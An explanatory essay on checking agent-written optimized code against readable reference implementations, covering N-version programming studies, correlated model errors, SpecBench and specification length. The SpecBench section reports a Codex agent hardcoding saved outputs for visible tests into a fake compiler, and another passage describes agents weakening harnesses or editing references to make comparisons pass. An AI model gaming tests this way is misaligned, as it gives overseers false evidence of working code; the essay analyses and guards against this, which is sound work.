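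Reading also revealed code that does nothing. The compiler contains a routine for common subexpression elimination, which avoids computing the same value twice, but Shape of Code found no sign of it in the output for a few test programs. harshanu.space found that the compiler produces identical files at higher and lower optimization settings. Tests that check only a program's results can't detect a missing optimization, because an unoptimized program still gives the right answers, just as a core without forwarding still matches Spike.

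### Three origins of a reference

| Origin | Example | Why trust it | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing and readable | Spike, for Verkor's core | Years of use by other designers | The definition of each instruction |
| Existing and unreadable | GCC, for Anthropic's compiler | Decades of use on real software | The harness and tests, and the C standard |
| Written by the agent | Mohammed's Python model | Only what the engineer has checked | The whole model |

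Spike and GCC existed before the agents started, so an agent's misreading of the RISC-V manual or the C standard could not have affected them. In ordinary use, that independence matters more than readability. Nothing in Verkor's account suggests that anyone read Spike for the project, but Spike still exposed the faulty jump.

Readability matters when the right answer is in doubt. GCC produces some result for nearly every program, including programs to which the C standard gives no meaning, and the result doesn't mark those cases. In Regehr's experiment, automatic shortening once produced such a program, and Codex went badly wrong trying to make the new compiler agree with the references. Regehr noticed only because he knows the standard well, and he discarded the work. With Spike, an engineer can look up the implementation of the instruction in question and compare it with the manual.

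A model the agent wrote is the weakest of the three as evidence, but it may be the easiest to check. The instruction set in Itoh and Kadomoto's study has fewer than 50 instructions, most of which need only a line or two of Python, so an engineer could read such a model in an afternoon. For a standard RISC-V core, the check takes even less work, because the team can run the Python model and Spike on the same random programs, without involving the core, and settle each disagreement from the manual. Mohammed's 8-bit processor has its own instruction format, so no such simulator exists for it, and the engineer has to read the model.

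A compiler with a proof of correctness still needs a trustworthy reference. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) deals with such compilers. The proof relies on a formal description of what each machine instruction does, so if a real processor behaves differently, the compiler can still produce a wrong program. Here too, the remedy is to test the description against something the agent did not write, in this case the processor itself.

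## Whether people can review the reference instead of the fast code

One reason to review the reference instead of the fast code is that there can be less to read. Suppose a reference takes 40 lines and its harness 60, and agents have written five fast versions of 300 lines each, for five kinds of processor. Reviewing the reference and the harness means reading 100 lines instead of 1,500. If the agents later rewrite all five versions, reviewing the new code means reading another 1,500 lines, while the reference and the harness need rereading only if somebody has changed them.

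Harnesses in real projects reduce the saving. ShardStore's models and harnesses together were a fifth as long as its production code. Fast versions may also need their own tests, for instance on inputs slightly longer than the number of items they handle per step. If each of the five versions in the example needs 20 more lines of tests, the reviewer reads 200 lines instead of 100. With a single fast version, the comparison is 120 lines against 300. But a line of assembly usually takes longer to understand than a line of plain C, so for code like FFmpeg's, counting lines probably understates the saving.

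### Conditions for skipping the fast code

Reading 100 lines in place of 1,500 makes sense only if it gives the reviewer good reason to trust the 1,500. That requires the following:

- The reference is right, and stays right as the product changes. Cedar's release rule exists for this reason.
- The reviewer can understand the reference. Nobody could approve GCC by reading it.
- The harness tries the inputs that matter.
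- The agent cannot change the reference or the harness without the reviewer noticing.

A reviewer who knows the requirement can judge whether a reference is correct and clear by reading it. Judging the choice of inputs is harder. The harness shows which inputs it tries, but the inputs it should try may depend on the fast code. For example, checkasm's test missed the black stripe because its rows were widely spaced. Language models do not reliably choose the right inputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 unit tests written by four models. The models covered boundary cases that they could infer directly, but mostly tried normal inputs and left unusual values unchecked, even for simple functions. Human testers have the same bias. If an agent wrote the harness, the part that generates inputs probably deserves the most careful reading.

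Reading alone cannot protect the reference and the harness from changes. An agent told to make a comparison pass can repair the fast version, but it can also loosen the tolerance, drop a difficult input length from the list, or edit the reference to match its own mistake. Any of these edits may change only a few characters among thousands of edited lines. A team can keep the reference and harness where the agent has no write permission, run the final comparison from a clean copy with new random inputs, and have a person approve every change to either file. Changes need to remain possible because references do contain errors, and an agent may be the first to find one.

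The fast version should not be able to call the reference. If it did, its output would match on every input but it would be no faster, and only a timing test would reveal this.

### Faults that leave the output unchanged

Comparing outputs misses some faults even when the reference and the inputs are good. Slowness is the obvious example, as Verkor's cores showed, so teams have to measure speed separately. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes GSO, a benchmark that adds a timed workload to each correctness harness. The required speedup is based on changes expert programmers made to real open-source code, and the agents tested achieved it on fewer than 5% of tasks.

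Memory use is similar. Suppose a routine fails to release one kilobyte each time it runs. A harness that calls it 10,000 times leaks 10 megabytes, which nobody notices, but a server that calls it a million times an hour leaks a gigabyte an hour and eventually crashes.

A timing leak is a fault in which the time a program takes reveals a secret. For example, a function that checks whether a submitted code matches a 16-byte secret might stop at the first wrong byte. It gives the right answer on every input, but it takes slightly longer for each correct leading byte. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can therefore find the bytes one by one, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 256^16. The reference may well have the same leak, because stopping at the first difference is the natural way to write a clear comparison. A reviewer could correctly conclude that all the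 reference's outputs are right and still miss the leak.

Concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, do change the output, but only sometimes. Suppose one thread of a fast version adds 5 to a shared total of 10 while another adds 7. If both read the 10 before either writes its result, the total ends up as 15 or 17 instead of 22. The reference has only one thread, so it always returns 22. The two programs may agree thousands of times before the fault appears, so ShardStore's engineers used tools that control the order of thread steps.

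For each of these properties that matters, a team needs a separate measurement or somebody who reads the fast code. Doing neither would be hard to justify in code that handles secrets.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A reviewer who is unsure whether the reference is right can take its agreement with the fast version as evidence that both are right only if the programmers who wrote them seldom make the same mistake.

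Engineers of safety-critical systems once relied on the same assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other on many inputs and treating every agreement as correct, as Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle does. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly.

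Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program examines radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, returning 241 yes-or-no results along the way. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th, called the gold program, which had already been through several million tests and a detailed group review.

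Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, including two inputs where eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that, if the programs had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail on only about 127 inputs.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of this program. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing only for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that the angle can also be 180. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. They found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs.

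Their table of joint failures shows how a team could miss failures by testing one such program against another. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same inputs. Comparing the two would have missed the failures wherever both gave the same wrong results. The gold program exposed every failure because it did not share the fault.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence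 predicts, not that it is useless.

### The same specification given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 language models running in five agent systems, such as Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs, with a new Python program as the reference.

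| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but they too failed together far more often than expected by chance. Changing the programming language did not help much. Many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did many pairs from different agent systems. But none of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed later.

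Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs used the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through them is centred at (5, −12) and has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they do not.

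Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But their totals fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 groups would contain at least two of the 18, close to the 5,452 that did fail. The worst group failed on 419 inputs. Voting therefore removed the faults that only one program had, including those of the program that failed 10,469 times, but not the shared fault.

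If a team had picked its reference and one fast version at random from the 48, there would be about a 14% chance that both were among those 18. Because every output is a yes or a no, two programs that get the same condition wrong give the same wrong answer. The harness would then report no disagreement on those 419 inputs.

A smaller cluster of failures arose because the specification leaves open whether to measure an angle from the inside or the outside, and the two methods can give different answers when an angle is very close to the limit. The reference measured from the inside, so the programs that measured from the outside counted as wrong. Hayes and Jones had warned that runnable specifications have this problem.

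The pattern extends beyond this one problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. On average, a single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, and five programs voting together did so 91% of the time. The gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, in which case the pass rate would have been about 95%. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

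Better models will not necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The questions were not about code, and all of the models are now old, but the trend is discouraging for a team that hopes to test one strong model against another.

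### When one agent writes both versions

When one agent writes a reference and then optimizes it, the two versions are even less independent. When Nogueira and colleagues had one model write all the voting programs, the benefit of voting fell below 30% of what independent programs would have given. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that most pairs of model-written solutions were highly similar, while human solutions differed more and contained a wider variety of errors.

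The order in which the reference and the fast code are written also seems to matter. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes experiments in which models wrote tests for code that was already faulty. The tests often repeated the fault and so agreed with the faulty code. They detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently of the code. The experiments did not cover references, but a reference that an agent derives from its own finished fast version could easily repeat that version's faults too.

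Comparing the two versions still catches slips in the optimization, such as a forgotten remainder loop or the wrong filler in a softmax. Most of the errors that Sarkar planted in GPU kernels were of this type. But the comparison can't catch a misunderstanding that both versions share. If an agent wrongly believes that three points fit in a circle only when the circle through all three is small enough, it will use that rule in both programs, and they will agree even on a million random inputs.

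In this situation, the reader is the only independent check on the reference's meaning, so reading it matters more than it would with a reference like Spike. The reference puts the rule in a few plain lines, where someone who knows the geometry may notice a mistake. But the reader can have the misconception that caused it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

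A second model is a weaker reviewer than it may appear. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that code review by similar models has the same weakness unless something deterministic, such as an executable test, decides the result. The paper bases this argument on other papers' findings. An executable test also helps only if its expected answers come from a source other than those models.

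A team can reduce the risk by having the agent write the reference first, from the requirement alone, and having a model from another company write the fast version. It can also add checks that neither model produced, such as worked examples from the specification or properties the answer must have (for example, softmax rows add up to 1). Mohammed's agent-written Python model had little of this protection.

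### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

Passing tests is weak evidence if the agent has seen all of them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *SpecBench* on 30 programming tasks, from a parser with a 1,500-line reference solution to an operating system kernel with a 110,000-line one. They work at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, one of the search tools in the study.

For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests, 59 on average. Each visible test checks one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combine the same features without adding requirements. For a database, separate visible tests join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. A reference solution passes both sets, so all the tests are achievable. The measure is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage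 of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents came close to passing every visible test, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search tool. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with references under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The text gives 27, and only for the 90th percentile, near the worst results. Size explained only a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't predict the gap on any one task well.

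The most blatant case was a C compiler by Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, saved the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that recognized each test program and looked up its saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

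Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. That seems too strong a term for unfinished work. The gap can also make a program look better than it is, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

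Giving the agents more tests helped only sometimes. When the visible set included combinations of features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is about one test. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

The lookup table would have failed immediately against a reference. SpecBench's agents worked against a fixed list of expected answers, but a harness with a runnable reference can generate a new input on every run and compute the right answer for it. The harness could still compare a million new queries with the reference and miss the disconnected database features if every query used one feature at a time. Someone has to decide that the generator should combine features, but they can get that idea from the specification without knowing anything about the agent's code.

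Zhao and colleagues also ran their tests on the compiler that Carlini's agents built. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all of the roughly 50 hidden tests it failed were among 61 invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. This supports Shape of Code's conclusion from reading the source. The hidden tests were not all new to this compiler, because 150 came from a GCC test suite that its agents had used.

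An earlier study, printed with the paper, shows why optimized code also needs to be timed inside the program that uses it. Agents optimized 43 GPU kernels, and Zhao and colleagues timed each kernel alone and then inside a complete training program. In 73.8% of cases the kernel was faster alone but either did not speed up training or failed there. Some of these kernels may be sound, because a kernel that accounts for little of the training time can hardly change the total time.

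### Specifications as long as the code

Reading a reference would save no time if it were as long as the program it specifies. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that precise specifications tend toward this length, because a document precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to become code, or something very like it. Gonzalez is responding to some advocates of coding agents, who expect people to write a specification document and agents to write the program.

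The main example is Symphony, OpenAI's system for managing coding agents, which OpenAI presents as a program that an agent can build from a document. The document lists database fields one by one, includes stretches of pseudocode, and gives the delay before retrying a failed task as a formula:

```
delay = min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)
```

In the Symphony specification, the first retry waits 10,000 milliseconds and each later one waits twice as long as the one before, up to a maximum, which is nearly what a line of the program would say. The specification is one sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, yet when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the programming language Haskell, the result had several bugs. After repairs, it still made no progress on a simple request to create an empty code repository. Gonzalez adds that most implementations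 of YAML, a common format for configuration files, still don't fully conform to its specification, even though the specification is very detailed and has a set of conformance tests.

One failed attempt in one language is limited evidence that agents cannot build programs from documents. The point about length is stronger, and it also applies to references, because every decision about what the program should do has to be written down somewhere. The retry rule has no shorter reference because the rule is the formula. A program that applies 200 tax rules needs a reference that contains all 200.

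A reference saves reviewers reading when the fast code is long because of optimization or the hardware rather than the task itself, as in tuned matrix multiplication or ShardStore's index. In an ordinary business application, most of the code may be decisions about the task, and a reviewer would gain little from reading them in a second program. Many programs contain both kinds of code, so a team could write references for the few heavily optimized routines and review the rest directly.

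Cedar's model is almost as long, relative to its Rust code, as Symphony's document is relative to OpenAI's program. But AWS can run the Cedar model, so a misunderstanding shows up as a disagreement on a particular request. With Symphony's document, which nobody can run, a misunderstanding can remain until a user encounters it.

### Code written for agents to read

Others doubt that human readability should remain the aim. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, argues that agents are becoming the main readers of code, and that many conventions suit only human memory. Programmers split a program into small files because people cannot hold a large one in mind. An agent must open each file separately, which uses up some of the limited text it can handle at once. In Ustynov's example, a typical Java web service spreads about 170 lines over eight or more files, and only about 18 of those lines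 perform the service's actual task. Ustynov recommends fewer and larger files, fewer layers and longer descriptive names.

The paper's experiment does not test any of this. Ustynov wrote the same 200 log entries from an imaginary online shop in several formats and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 five questions about each. The compressed format was 17% shorter than the plain-English one, but the model had to work out the abbreviations, so the whole session used 67% more text and took seven minutes instead of 96 seconds. The model answered every question correctly in every format. For logs, at least, the format that was easier for people to read also worked better for the model. Ustynov acknowledges that the recommendations about code structure are untested, and that code arranged for agents would be harder for people to review.

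Keeping a reference would reduce the conflict. Agents could arrange the fast version however suited them, people would read a reference written for them, and the harness would check one against the other. That works for code with a short reference. In a web service where only 18 lines do the task, removing the other 150 would be better.

### How well people read references

Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all tested programs rather than readers, so their results cannot show whether a person finds more faults in a 40-line reference than in 300 lines of optimized code. An experiment could test this by planting the same misunderstanding in both versions, such as a missing "+ 1" in the byte average, and giving each version to a different group of programmers with the written requirement and the same amount of time. Programmers would probably find the fault more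 often in the reference, but the size of the advantage would matter to a team deciding whether to rely on reviewing the reference.

Faults in the references are some indirect evidence that readers miss things. Anyone could read Sail's description of saturating subtraction and the short ISAMAX loop in the reference BLAS, yet each had a fault involving an unusual input. A reader who checks only ordinary numbers will miss such faults, so a reviewer probably does better to list unusual inputs and trace each one through the reference.

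Some developers have mostly stopped reading the fast code, even without a reference to review instead. *Software 2.0*, a post on the developer Aaron Stannard's website, describes a parser for Bash and PowerShell commands whose code the author rarely reads. An AI assistant called Netclaw uses the parser to decide whether a command matches one a person has already approved, so a parsing error could let an unapproved command run. Agents write the parser, and Codex once worked on it unattended for about two and a half days. The tests contain thousands of commands, many taken from real use, with their expected results, and all of them run in under a minute. When the parser misreads a command in practice, the author adds that command to the tests.

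The post calls this "verification" rather than testing because it tries to be exhaustive. But thousands of examples are still a sample of an unlimited number of possible commands, and someone has to write down the right result for each example. The post also says that understanding of Bash and PowerShell syntax is "not nearly comprehensive enough" to model it in full, which makes errors in the expected results harder to notice. An independent reference would help. PowerShell comes with its own parser, and a harness could compare the code's results with the parser's on any number of new commands.

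The author does not recommend the practice for most software. According to the post, it works for this parser because the task is narrow, checking takes little effort, and the author also runs the main program that uses the parser and so learns of mistakes quickly. For other projects, the author advises reading most of the code that models write. Even for the parser, the author reads the guide for programmers who want to use it and checks whether Netclaw asks for approval of commands it should already recognize.
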